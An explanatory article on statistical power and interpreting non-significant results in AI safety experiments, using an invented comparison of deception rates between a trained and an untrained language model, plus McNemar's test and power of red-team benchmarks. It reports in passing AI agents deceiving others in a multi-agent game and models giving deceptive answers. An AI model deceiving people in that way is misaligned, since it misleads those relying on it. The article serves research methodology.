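# Statistical power and what a non-significant result can show in AI safety experiments

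## What a significance test reports and what a non-significant result leaves open

Statistical power is the probability that a test comes out significant if the true effect has a stated size. When power is low, an experiment will usually miss a real effect, so a non-significant result is poor evidence that the effect is absent. Medicine and psychology have struggled with this problem for decades, and it also matters in AI safety research. Researchers there often train a model in some new way, compare its behaviour with that of a model trained as usual, and report "no significant difference". That may be disappointing, if they hoped the new method would reduce deception, or a relief, if they hoped a safeguard would not make the model less capable. Statisticians call this a null or non-significant result. Both terms describe the outcome of the test and do not mean that there was no effect.

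### A comparison of two models

Suppose a language model gives deceptive answers to 20% of the questions in an evaluation, and a researcher hopes a new training method will lower the rate to 15%. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes real experiments of this kind, in which AI agents devised training methods to reduce deception and nine other failures, measured on public benchmarks.

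The invented experiment compares a model trained with the new method to a model trained without it. These two conditions are called arms. Each arm has one run, which is one complete training of a model from its own random seed (the number that fixes the random choices made during training). Each arm also gets its own random draw of 100 items, where an item is one prompt, question or scenario. A judge labels each answer deceptive or not, and the share of deceptive answers is the arm's outcome rate. Suppose the results come out exactly as the researcher hoped, with 20 deceptive answers in the untreated arm and 15 in the treated arm.

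The effect size is how much the method changes the true rate, which is the rate we would measure with unlimited items. The observed reduction of five percentage points is an estimate of the effect size. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to chance. For the difference between these two rates, it is √(0.20 × 0.80/100 + 0.15 × 0.85/100) = 0.054, or 5.4 points, which is slightly larger than the observed reduction.

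The null hypothesis is usually that the two true rates are equal. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were correct. The observed difference of five points is 0.93 standard errors from zero, which gives p = 0.35. A result is significant if its p-value is below a threshold that the researcher fixes in advance, by convention 0.05, so this result is not significant. A false positive would be a significant result from a training method that does nothing, and the threshold limits these to 5% of many experiments on such methods. A false negative would be a non-significant result from a method that does cut deception from 20% to 15%.

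In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress the words "every other assumption" because a p-value tests all the assumptions together, including unstated ones. Among other things, the test here assumes that the 100 items are independent of one another and that a single run represents the training method in general, and both assumptions are often false in practice.

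With 100 items per arm, the test would have reached significance only if the treated model had given 10 or fewer deceptive answers. That result would have made the method look twice as effective as the researcher hoped.

### What the interval still contains

A 95% confidence interval is the range of true differences that the same test would not reject at the 0.05 threshold. It extends 1.96 standard errors (10.5 points here) to either side of the estimate, from −5.5 to +15.5 points. A negative number means that the method increased deception. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true difference. Greenland and colleagues warn against concluding that this particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it.

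Nothing obliges the researcher to test only a difference of zero. The same data can be set against any other true effect, with these results:

| True effect of the method | p-value of the data against it |
|---|---|
| Deception rises by 5 points | 0.06 |
| No change | 0.35 |
| Deception falls by 5 points | 1.00 |
| Deception falls by 10 points | 0.35 |
| Deception falls by 15 points | 0.06 |
| Deception falls by 20 points (none left) | 0.005 |

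A five-point reduction fits the data best. A ten-point reduction, which would halve the rate of deception, fits exactly as well as no effect does. Only the last row falls below the threshold. A researcher who wrote that "the method did not reduce deception" would be choosing the second row and ignoring four others that are also above the threshold, which include some harm and some very worthwhile benefits.

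A higher p-value would not support the claim. If both models had given 20 deceptive answers, p would be 1, the highest possible value, but the interval would still run from about −11 to +11 points, with the hoped-for reduction well inside it. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) states that a high p-value shows only that the data are unsurprising if the null hypothesis is true. The same data may be just as unsurprising if it is false.

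Whether a sample is large enough depends partly on the size of the effect, because large effects are easy to detect. *Four Bridges* (2026) reports a game for several AI agents in which one agent knows which room is deadly and can warn or mislead the others. The untreated model behaved deceptively in 86% of games, and the model given a form of honesty training did so in 6%, with 49 games per arm. The interval for that difference runs from roughly 68 to 91 percentage points, so the difference is far too large to attribute to chance. But the paper also reports "no evidence that either intervention impaired play", and 49 games per arm is a small sample for that claim. On a yes-or-no measure of play with a rate near 50%, the interval for the difference between arms would extend about 20 points either side of the estimate.

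### Five explanations of a null result

When a comparison is not significant, the intervention may have no effect. It may have a real effect that is smaller than the smallest worthwhile effect, which is the smallest one that would change what the researcher does (and which the researcher should fix before seeing the data). Noise may have hidden a worthwhile effect. The measure may be insensitive, so that behaviour changed and the score did not. Or the researcher may not have applied the intervention properly, because of a bug or because the training was too weak to take hold. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* similarly distinguishes true nulls, genuine effects in underpowered studies and ambiguous effects, and notes that the p-value alone cannot tell them apart.

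The confidence interval can be more informative because its width reflects the noise. Suppose the researcher had used 10,000 items per arm and found rates of 20.0% and 19.8%. The interval would run from −0.9 to +1.3 points. Under the assumptions already mentioned, a five-point reduction would then be implausible, leaving either no effect or a very small one. No finite experiment can distinguish between those two, because some effects will always be too small to detect. For most decisions, this doesn't matter. If a one-point difference in deception would not change anyone's choice of training method, the researcher doesn't need to distinguish it from zero. An equivalence test formalizes this reasoning by testing whether the data can reject a difference as large as a stated margin.

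An insensitive measure is a harder problem, because a narrow interval describes only what was measured. *Four Bridges* illustrates how far two sensible measures of the same intervention can diverge. After honesty training, the informed agent disclosed the danger in 94% of games, yet an uninformed agent still walked into the deadly room in 22% of games. The trained model's warnings were short, and 37% of the uninformed agents voiced scepticism about them. A researcher who counted only entries into the room would therefore be measuring how persuasive the warnings were as well as how honest the model was, and could miss a change in honesty that a count of disclosures would catch.

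If the intervention was never applied, collecting more data can make a null result more misleading. For example, a training script that loads the wrong file may produce two copies of the same model, and each additional item then narrows the interval around zero and makes the null result look more convincing. A manipulation check guards against this by separately measuring whether the intervention changed the model as intended. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), a study of two open-weight models, plans to calculate every contrast between conditions, but uses manipulation checks to decide whether each contrast counts as evidence about the intended manipulation. The untreated arm needs checking too. One intervention in *Four Bridges* steers the model's internal activity towards honesty, and the paper notes that even a steering strength of zero is a weak intervention. Anyone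 who took that setting for an untreated control could underestimate the effect of steering.

Given enough data, a statistical comparison can distinguish a worthwhile effect from a negligible one, but a researcher has to use other means to rule out an insensitive measure or a failed intervention.

### "Negative" trials and how people read them

*The importance of beta, the type II error and sample size* (Freiman, Chalmers and colleagues, 1978) re-examined 71 randomised medical trials with "negative" results to see what size of effect each could have detected. Sixty-seven of them had more than a 10% risk of missing a true improvement of 25%, and 50 had the same risk of missing an improvement of 50%. (A fall in deception from 20% to 15% is also a relative improvement of 25%.) The trials' 90% confidence intervals were still compatible with an improvement of 25% in 57 of the 71 trials, and with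 an improvement of 50% in 34. Many of the treatments that doctors had labelled "no different from control" had not had a fair test.

The title of Altman and Bland (1995), *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, is the phrase that most people now use for the mistake. They objected to calling a non-significant trial "negative", because the word implies that the trial has shown there is no difference, when usually it has shown only "an absence of evidence of a difference". Their example is a trial that compared the drug octreotide with sclerotherapy, an injection treatment, in patients with bleeding from swollen veins. A sample size calculation had called for 1,800 patients, but the trial enrolled 100. If the treatments truly differed by the amount the investigators thought worthwhile, the trial had a 5% chance of a significant result, about the same chance that a test at the 0.05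 threshold has when two treatments are identical. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

Such mistakes can add up across a literature. Altman and Bland also describe 24 trials that treated heart attack patients with drugs that dissolve blood clots, mostly streptokinase. Only five had significant results, but all 24 together showed a 22% reduction in deaths. The non-significant results of most of the trials had long delayed recognition of streptokinase's value. Greenland and colleagues point out that five studies with p = 0.10 each, none of them significant, give p = 0.01 when combined by a standard formula.

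The warnings have had limited success. In a 2019 comment in *Nature*, Valentin Amrhein, Sander Greenland and Blake McShane called for an end to the label "statistically significant", and more than 800 scientists supported them. According to *There is life beyond the statistical significance* (Ciapponi, Belizán and colleagues, 2021), the comment reported that 402 of 791 articles in five journals (51%) wrongly read non-significant results as showing "no effect".

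A newer count found a higher error rate. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined the discussion sections of 599 psychology articles and estimated that 76% to 85% of articles that discuss a non-significant finding misinterpret it as the absence of an effect. Between 4% and 8% explicitly raised the possibility that the study had missed a real effect. The 76% to 85% estimate is somewhat uncertain because the coding was strict, counting wording such as "the groups were similar" as an error, and two coders judging the same statement agreed only 79% of the time on whether it contained an error. But an estimated 54% to 62% of articles claimed outright that the effect does not exist in the population. None of the 599 articles specified a smallest effect of interest.

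In language model evaluation, a more common problem may be that researchers run no significance test. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) says the usual practice is to report one accuracy figure per model and declare the higher one better. Chandrahas reanalysed a public ranking of nine models and found that three of the eight gaps in accuracy between adjacent models were not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. These three results leave open which model in each pair is better, and they do not show that the two are equally good.

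*Statistical significance and its critics* agrees that it is a fallacy to infer "no effect" from a non-significant result, but argues for explaining the fallacy and keeping the label "statistically significant". Inferring "no effect" from every non-significant result would produce a high rate of false negatives, as the theory of testing itself shows. Both sides reject the inference from p > 0.05 to "no effect", so their disagreement has limited bearing on how to read null results. How authors present a result probably matters more. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, review research on Australian students in which 39% read non-significant results as "no effect" when shown test output, compared with 13% when shown confidence intervals.

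### One significant result beside one that is not

People make the same mistake when they compare two experiments and treat a significant result in one and a non-significant result in the other as evidence that the effects differ. Suppose the researcher tries the training method on a second model, again with 100 items per arm, and deceptive answers fall from 20 to 9, a reduction of 11 points with a standard error of 4.9 (p = 0.025). Only the second result is significant, but the reduction is six points larger than on the first model, and the standard error of that difference is √(5.4² + 4.9²) = 7.3 points. The p-value for the difference is 0.41, so there is little reason to think that the models responded differently.

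Gelman and Stern (2006) state the general point in their title, *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant*. They argue that even large gaps between p-values can come from small differences between effects, which goes beyond the familiar complaint that p = 0.049 and p = 0.051 are nearly the same. Gelman's later post *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares p = 0.2, which almost everyone would dismiss, with p = 0.005, which most would call strong evidence. The corresponding estimates lie 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero. If they come from two repetitions of one experiment, the gap between them is only 1.1 times the standard error of their difference, and chance often produces gaps of that size.

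Two studies can produce the same estimate even when only one is statistically significant. In an example from Greenland and colleagues, two trials both observe a difference of exactly 3, but one has a standard error of 2 and the other a standard error of 1, so their p-values are 0.13 and 0.003. Even well-designed studies of a real effect will often seem to conflict because exactly one of them reaches significance. If two studies each have 80% power, the chance of this is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%.

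A case from language modelling combines both errors. Models tend to predict text less well in languages such as Turkish, which build long words from many small parts, than in languages such as Spanish, where a single ending carries several meanings. Catherine Arnett and Benjamin Bergen asked whether unequal amounts of training data explained the gap. According to Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, the gap had a p-value of 0.077 in models whose training data corrected for this, and Arnett and Bergen concluded that the gap was gone because of the correction. A p-value above the threshold does not show that the gap closed or that the correction narrowed it. Showing that the correction narrowed it would take an estimate of the change in the gap, with its own standard error.

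## How to calculate the power of a comparison between two models

In the invented experiment, 100 items per arm gave a non-significant result even though the deception rate fell exactly as the researcher had hoped. The researcher could have foreseen this by calculating the power before training a model. Power depends on the size of the true effect, the noise in the measured rates, the number of items and the significance threshold, so the calculation requires assumed values for all four.

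### From the threshold to a number of items

If a model's true deception rate is p and it answers n independent items, the standard error of its observed rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). When two models answer separate sets of items, the squares of their standard errors add. (Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives both rules for language model evaluations.) With a true rate of p1 in the untreated arm, p2 in the treated arm and n items in each, the standard error of the difference is therefore

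√([p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / n)

The test is significant at the 0.05 level when the observed difference lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Over many repetitions, observed differences scatter around the true difference in a bell curve. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of the repetitions would fall short of the threshold and power would be 50%. For 80% power, only a fifth of the curve may fall short, and in a bell curve a fifth of the area lies more than 0.84 standard errors below the centre. The true difference must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting p1 − p2 equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

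n per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

For a fall from 20% to 15%, the term in square brackets is 0.16 + 0.1275 = 0.2875 and the squared difference is 0.0025, so n = 7.85 × 0.2875/0.0025, or about 903 items per arm. For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84 and n rises to about 1,210.

Power falls to 46% with 400 items per arm, 26% with 200 and 15% with 100. The researcher who used 100 items had an 85% chance of missing the effect, even if the method worked as well as hoped.

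The formula divides by the square of the difference, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of items required. Detecting a fall from 20% to 10% requires 197 items per arm, while detecting a fall from 20% to 17.5% requires about 3,820.

Like the test, the formula assumes that items are independent and the run is representative. It also assumes that the judge makes no mistakes. Giving both models the same items can reduce the number of items needed. If results vary between training runs, extra items cannot make up for too few runs.

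*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) recommends simulation for designs that have no ready formula. To compare a model that deceives 20% of the time with one that deceives 15% of the time, a program would draw 100 simulated answers from each, run the planned test, and record whether the result is significant in the right direction. After thousands of repetitions, the share of such results is the power. The researcher has to choose the test and write down every assumption first, and can then rerun the program with less favourable assumptions.

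Collecting several answers to each question also reduces noise. Miller splits the noise into two parts, the variation due to the choice of questions and the variation in the model's answers to the same question. Extra answers reduce only the second part. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

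### The smallest effect a design can detect

Researchers often can't choose the number of items, because the benchmark already exists or the budget is spent. They can then use the same formula to calculate the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that the design detects with a stated power, usually 80%. For 80% power and a two-sided test at the 0.05 level, it is about 2.8 standard errors. The table shows the smallest detectable fall, in percentage points, for the same test with separate items in each arm.

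| Rate in the untreated arm | 100 items per arm | 400 items | 1,000 items | 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19.1 | 9.8 | 6.2 | 2.8 |
| 20% | 13.2 | 7.3 | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 8.9 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| 5% | none | 3.5 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The "none" means that with 100 items per arm, even a method that eliminated the behaviour would produce a significant result less than 80% of the time, though the formula is only rough there because the expected counts are tiny. When the starting rate is lower, the smallest detectable fall is smaller in percentage points but larger as a share of that rate. With 1,000 items per arm, a researcher can detect a fall of about an eighth from a rate of 50%, but a rate of 5% has to fall by nearly half.

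Harmful outputs from current models are often uncommon, so a safety benchmark may need thousands of prompts to detect a difference between two models. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the power of eight published test suites to detect that one model produces harmful output half as often as another. If the worse model does so on 1% of prompts, 80% power requires about 3,680 prompts for each model with a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement, and about 4,670 with a two-sided test. On the one-sided test, two widely cited suites, AdvBench with 520 prompts and HarmBench with 400, have 23% and 19% power, and the largest of the eight, with 2,100 items, has 59%. A two-sided test would have less power. If the worse model's rate is 8%, half of the suites have adequate power. Kaur assumed these harm rates, so the results show what the suites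 could detect at those rates, not how harmful any real model is.

Null results are much easier to interpret when a paper states its minimum detectable effect. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tests whether AI agents that refuse harmful requests in words also refuse to carry them out with software tools. It reports a minimum detectable effect of 10 to 13 percentage points at about 252 observations per condition, so a non-significant result there cannot rule out a five-point effect. The true minimum is probably somewhat higher, because the observations include repeated runs of the same scenarios and the test ignores the resulting correlation, as the paper acknowledges.

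### Choosing the effect to look for

Nobody knows the true effect before the experiment, so the researcher has to choose an effect size to put in the formula. The best choice for making a null result useful is the smallest worthwhile effect. Suppose a new training method takes a week of computing time and makes the model slightly wordier, and the team would accept these drawbacks for a five-point fall in deception but not for a two-point fall. The experiment should then have good power to detect a five-point fall.

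*Guidelines for effective sample size determination* (Lenth, 2001) follows the same order in a medical example. The trial is meant to detect a 15 mm Hg drop in blood pressure, and past experiments provide only the expected standard deviation, 20 mm Hg.

Many researchers instead take the target from a small pilot, which is risky. With 50 items per arm, the standard error of the difference is 7.6 points, so if the true reduction in deception is five points, a pilot could easily show anything from a 10-point increase to a 20-point fall. If it shows a 10-point fall, the formula gives 197 items per arm. The researcher believes this sample will give 80% power, but its power to detect the true five-point effect is 26%. The problem is worse because researchers tend to follow up the pilots that looked promising and drop the others. Published effects are selected in a similar way when significant results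 are easier to publish.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, also object to basing power calculations on the smallest worthwhile effect. That effect can be far larger than any that is likely to exist, in which case the calculation will make an underpowered study look adequate. They prefer a realistic range of effects taken from outside the study, such as from a literature review. This is good advice for judging whether an experiment is likely to find something, but the smallest worthwhile effect is still the right target for a researcher who has to decide whether to adopt a method. If similar methods have never reduced deception by more than one point, and only a reduction of at least five would justify adopting a new one, the team may not need the experiment.

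### Power calculated from the result

After a non-significant result, authors and reviewers often want to know whether the experiment had enough power. Some statistics packages report observed power, which is the power the test would have if the true effect were equal to the observed one. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, found that 19 applied journals had published articles recommending some form of power calculation after the experiment, and that two of those journals had a policy of asking authors for one.

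Observed power adds no information to the p-value, which determines it completely. For the test used here, p = 0.35 always gives observed power of 15%, p = 0.20 gives 25% and p = 0.05 gives about 50%. The last figure follows from the derivation above, because a result with p = 0.05 is exactly at the significance threshold, and if the true effect is also there, half of all repetitions will fall below it. Every non-significant result from a test like this therefore has observed power below about 50%, so low observed power does not excuse a particular null result.

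In the invented experiment with 100 items, the observed reduction happened to equal the hoped-for one, so observed power and power against the hoped-for effect are both 15%. A larger experiment separates them. Suppose the researcher uses 900 items per arm, which gives 80% power against a five-point reduction, and consider two possible outcomes, both non-significant:

| Deceptive answers, untreated and treated | Reduction | p-value | Observed power | 95% interval for the reduction |
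|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 and 171 | 1.0 points | 0.59 | 8% | −2.7 to +4.7 |
| 180 and 149 | 3.4 points | 0.06 | 47% | −0.1 to +7.0 |

The first experiment's interval excludes a five-point reduction, which is what the researcher needed to know, but its observed power of 8% makes it look nearly worthless. People who rely on observed power also reason that a null result is better evidence of no effect when power is high. By that logic, the second experiment supports "no effect" more strongly than the first, although it came much closer to showing a reduction. Hoenig and Heisey call this the "power approach paradox".

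AI researchers still sometimes calculate power at the observed effect size. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which examines whether human forecasters have picked up the biases of language models, reports an estimated effect of 0.023 with a standard error of 0.025, and "only 23% power at the observed effect size". That 23% follows from the p-value of the paper's one-sided test. The paper also gives a minimum detectable effect of 0.063 and a 95% interval from −0.027 to +0.073, which add information that the p-value alone doesn't provide.

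*JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how much AI judges' verdicts depend on the wording of their instructions, contains a less obvious version. It labels a comparison "underpowered" when the minimum detectable effect is larger than the observed effect. Since the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 standard errors, a comparison gets this label whenever an ordinary two-sided test gives p > 0.005. The paper correctly warns, though, that a small estimate from such a comparison is not evidence of a small effect.

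Hoenig and Heisey also reject a more respectable argument, in which the researcher concludes from a non-significant result that an important effect doesn't exist because the test had high power to detect it. The second row of the table shows why this fails. The design had 80% power to detect a five-point reduction and the result was not significant, but five points is well inside the interval and fits the data better than zero does. In their own example, a test has about 97% power to detect an effect of 4 and the result is not significant, but the 95% interval extends to 4.01, so it includes 4.

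Power describes what a design was likely to find before anyone saw the data. Once the data are in, the interval shows which effects remain plausible, and a paper should report it as the evidence. A paper can also report the power to detect an effect size fixed in advance, as a description of the design. This power can be calculated after the experiment, as long as the effect size doesn't come from the results. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) defends some later calculations on similar grounds. *Plausible but Not Valid* (August 2026), which tests language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, has a table headed "post-hoc power analysis" that is harmless despite its name, because it doesn't use the observed effects. Its figure of 0.28 standard deviations for 100 paired observations is 2.8/√100.

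*Memory Canonicalization* (2026) is a small pilot study of how language models' stored memories drift when a different model takes over. On its main measure, one change to the system made a difference of 0.009 (95% interval −0.014 to +0.033), and the minimum detectable effect was about 0.033. The paper sensibly concludes that the study cannot distinguish no true effect from an effect too small to detect with 172 items.

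### Why significant results from small experiments exaggerate

Low power also inflates the estimates that reach significance. With 100 items per arm, only observed reductions of about 10 points or more are significant, so if the true reduction is five points, the significant estimates will average about 13 points.

Gelman and Carlin call this a Type M (magnitude) error. They measure it with the exaggeration ratio, the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. In the running example, the ratio is about 2.7 with 100 items per arm, 1.5 with 400 and 1.12 with 903. Gelman and Carlin find that exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below about 50%. When power is below about 10%, significant results also have a serious chance of having the wrong sign, which they call a Type S (sign) error.

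Their main example is a 2007 study of 2,972 people, which found that very attractive parents were more likely to have daughters. Girls made up 56% of these parents' first-born children, compared with 48% for other parents (p = 0.015). Research on sex ratios has usually found differences of around one percentage point or less, so Gelman and Carlin calculated how a study of this size would perform if the true difference were one point. It would have about 6% power. A significant result would have a 19% chance of being in the wrong direction, and the estimated difference would be, on average, eight times the true one. Even a sample of nearly 3,000, which is large for psychology, is too small to detect such a small effect reliably.

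An exaggerated estimate can make a method that works look like one that has failed to replicate. Suppose a team tests the training method with 100 items per arm and, by chance, finds a 13-point reduction, which it publishes. Using the formula, a second team calculates that a replication needs only 105 items per arm for 80% power against a 13-point effect. If the true reduction is five points, the replication has about 16% power and will probably find nothing significant. Readers may then conclude that the original finding was false, although the method reduces deception by the five points that the running example's researcher hoped for. With 900 items per arm, the second team would probably get a significant result, but its estimate would be less than half the published one and might still disappoint people.

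Exaggerated estimates can go uncorrected for a long time if nobody repeats the experiments. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a pilot survey of ten alignment papers, none of which cited an independent replication of its central claim. The survey cannot establish how common replication is, because one person coded only ten papers and a paper cannot normally cite replications that came after it. But it gives no reason to think that replication routinely corrects effect sizes in the field.

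There is some dispute about how useful these calculations are in practice. Gelman (2016), in *more on my paper with john carlin on type m and type s errors*, admits to recommending tools he would not typically use himself, because they still summarise results by whether they are significant. Lakens (2025), in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, finds this surprising, given how forcefully the original paper recommends the tools, and considers them mainly useful as rhetoric. Regardless of this dispute, when power is low and people select results for significance, the selected estimates will be too large on average.

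### Power in language research

Card and colleagues made the first broad attempt to measure power in research on language models and related systems. They looked at GLUE, a popular collection of language-understanding tests, and compared the minimum detectable effect on each test with the average gain in papers that claimed a new best score. These comparisons used the same items for both models, so the detectable effects are smaller than the formula above would give. On three of the tests, the typical gain was still too small to detect reliably:

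| Test | Items | Minimum detectable gain | Average claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 147 | 5.26 points | 1.72 points |
| MRPC (recognising paraphrases) | 1,725 | 1.62 points | 0.63 points |
| SST-2 (judging whether film reviews are positive) | 1,821 | 1.02 points | 0.57 points |

The larger tests had more power. On QNLI, which has 5,463 items, papers claimed an average gain of 1.31 points, and the minimum detectable gain was 0.55. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the comparisons behind the claimed improvements had adequate power. Most of the papers had not reported a significance test on the test set, so this estimate relies on a model of how often the systems' answers would have agreed.

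Studies that asked people to rate text had even less statistical power. In a sample of 117 comparisons from 41 papers at a 2019 conference, 69% used 100 items or fewer. With three raters per item and typical levels of disagreement, 100 items gave adequate power only if one system beat the other by about 0.2 or more on a scale from 0 to 1.

Newer surveys suggest little has changed. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers that used human judges to evaluate longer pieces of generated text, all from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. None used a power analysis to choose its sample size, and only 9% reported statistical metrics such as confidence intervals or tests. They coded the papers leniently, giving credit for any information at all. Twenty-six of the papers dealt with safety or jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its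 safety training).

The median sample in that survey was 170. For a yes-or-no outcome with a rate near 50%, 170 separate items per arm would give a minimum detectable effect of about 15 percentage points. Benchmarks with automatic scoring could use far more items, but *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found that only 16% of 445 papers introducing language model benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. For most of these papers, readers have to calculate the minimum detectable effect themselves from the rates and the number of items, if the paper gives them.

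## Comparing two models on the same items

The 903 items per arm in the running example assume that the two models answer different items, but both models can usually answer the same ones. Some items elicit a deceptive answer from almost any model, and others from almost none. When each model gets its own random draw, one may get more of the deception-eliciting items by chance, which adds noise to the comparison. Giving both models the same items removes this noise, but only if the researcher compares the models item by item. A test that treats the two overall rates as if they came from separate items loses this benefit.

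### The variance of a paired difference

For any kind of score, the variance of the difference between models A and B on one item is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2r × SD(A) × SD(B)

where SD is the standard deviation and r is the correlation between the two models' scores across items. With separate items, r is zero. With shared items it is usually positive, because even unrelated models tend to find the same questions hard, and Miller therefore calls the reduction in variance "free".

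For pass/fail outcomes there is a simpler form. Score an item +1 if only the untreated model deceives (the item improves), −1 if only the treated model deceives (it worsens), and 0 if both models do the same. The average score is the difference between the two deception rates. The average squared score is the discordance rate, the share of items on which the two models get different outcomes. A variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so here it is the discordance rate minus the squared difference. The number of items for 80% power is then

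n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (discordance − difference²) / difference²

The same fall in deception from 20% to 15% can need very different numbers of items:

| Items that improve | Items that worsen | Discordance rate | Correlation | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 12% | 29% | 0 | 903 |
| 10% | 5% | 15% | 0.49 | 463 |
| 6% | 1% | 7% | 0.77 | 212 |
| 5% | 0% | 5% | 0.84 | 149 |

In the first row, the models' answers are unrelated, so pairing does not increase the power of the test. In the second row, the paired design needs 463 items and 926 answers, while the unpaired design needs 1,806 of each.

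The second row is probably the most realistic. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired variance is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the models' accuracy, or about half the unpaired variance. At a rate of 17.5%, midway between the two arms, this rule gives 0.144, close to the second row's 0.1475. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, similarly found that 40 comparisons among five open-weight models would have needed a median of 2.15 times as many items with an unpaired design (range 1.33 to 5.39). Wang's benchmarks all measured whether answers were correct, so the rule may not hold for deception. A light intervention on a single starting model may also cause fewer disagreements than the rule implies.

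A small pilot is a poor guide to the size of an effect, but it can give a usable estimate of the discordance rate. With 50 items and a true rate of 15%, the estimate will typically be within about five points. To detect a five-point effect, a researcher needs 306 items if the discordance rate is 10% and 620 if it is 20%, so planning for the higher figure is safer.

Kotawala warns against taking a sample-size formula that counts only one model's noise and multiplying the result by 1 − r, which gives half the required number of items. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of r = 0.30, this gives 515 items instead of the correct 1,028. Multiplying by 1 − r is fine when the formula counts both models' noise. With r = 0.49, for example, a two-model figure of 903 items falls to about 460.

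When the evaluation set is fixed, the minimum detectable effect is roughly 2.8 × √(discordance/n). *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) applies this to two ways of choosing which frames of a video a model sees. Out of 200 questions, the model answered 18 correctly only with one method and 17 only with the other. This is a discordance rate of 17.5%, which gives a minimum detectable effect of 8.3 points, so the nearly even split does not show that the methods are equally good. Other comparisons in the paper, on the same number of questions, had discordance rates of 2.5% to 7.5% and minimum detectable effects of about 3 to 5 points. Readers therefore need both the discordance rate and the number of items to judge a null result from a paired design.

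### McNemar's test

The standard test for paired pass/fail outcomes is McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. Suppose both models answer the same 400 items, with these results:

| | Treated model deceives | Treated model does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Untreated model deceives** | 40 | 40 |
| **Untreated model does not** | 20 | 300 |

The untreated model deceives on 80 items (20%) and the treated model on 60 (15%). Only the untreated model deceives on 40 items, and only the treated model deceives on 20. If the training method had no effect, each of these 60 items would be equally likely to go either way. McNemar's statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum, (40 − 20)²/60 = 6.67, which gives p = 0.01. An exact binomial test gives p = 0.013.

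An unpaired test, which treats the two overall rates as if they came from separate items, would give p = 0.06 and a 95% interval from −0.3 to +10.3 points. The paired interval runs from 1.2 to 8.8. Both tests use the same data, so the null result comes entirely from the choice of test. When a paper reports a null result from an unpaired test on shared items, the item-level outcomes are worth requesting.

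The 340 items on which the models agree do not affect the test, though they affect the size of the difference in percentage points. A large evaluation set can therefore contain little information if the models almost always agree. With only five disagreements, the exact two-sided p-value can't go below 0.0625, even if all five favour the same model. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests how AI agents handle authorisation in 45 paired scenarios, reports its detectable effect separately for each plausible number of disagreements.

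### Finding small losses in accuracy

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, used McNemar's test to check whether techniques that make a model cheaper to run also make it less accurate. Many of these techniques store or process the model's numbers with less precision. Since only a loss of accuracy mattered, they used an exact one-sided version of the test, which asks whether more items worsened than chance would explain. Four of their comparisons with the original models, across several benchmarks, show how it behaves:

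| Change to the model | Items | Worsened | Improved | Loss of accuracy | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, plain rerun | 25,282 | 163 | 168 | −0.02 points | 0.63 |
| Llama 8B, stored in 8 bits | 25,282 | 1,095 | 1,106 | −0.04 points | 0.60 |
| Llama 8B, some intermediate results in 8 bits | 25,282 | 1,241 | 1,042 | 0.79 points | 0.00002 |
| Llama 70B, some intermediate results in 8 bits | 20,282 | 453 | 395 | 0.29 points | 0.025 |

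An unpaired one-sided test would give p-values of about 0.04 and 0.28 for the last two rows. The evidence of a loss is convincing for the 8B model but weaker for the 70B model, because one p-value of 0.025 is not surprising among the 13 altered models that Kübler and colleagues tested.

The null result in the second row is informative. Storing the model in 8 bits changed the outcome on 8.7% of items, almost as many as in the third row, but the changes cancelled out, and the 95% interval excludes a loss of more than about a third of a point. Frequent disagreement between two models is therefore not evidence that one is worse. Even the plain rerun changed 1.3% of outcomes, because rounding errors can alter an answer. Other changes that should in theory have made no difference altered up to 2.8% of outcomes.

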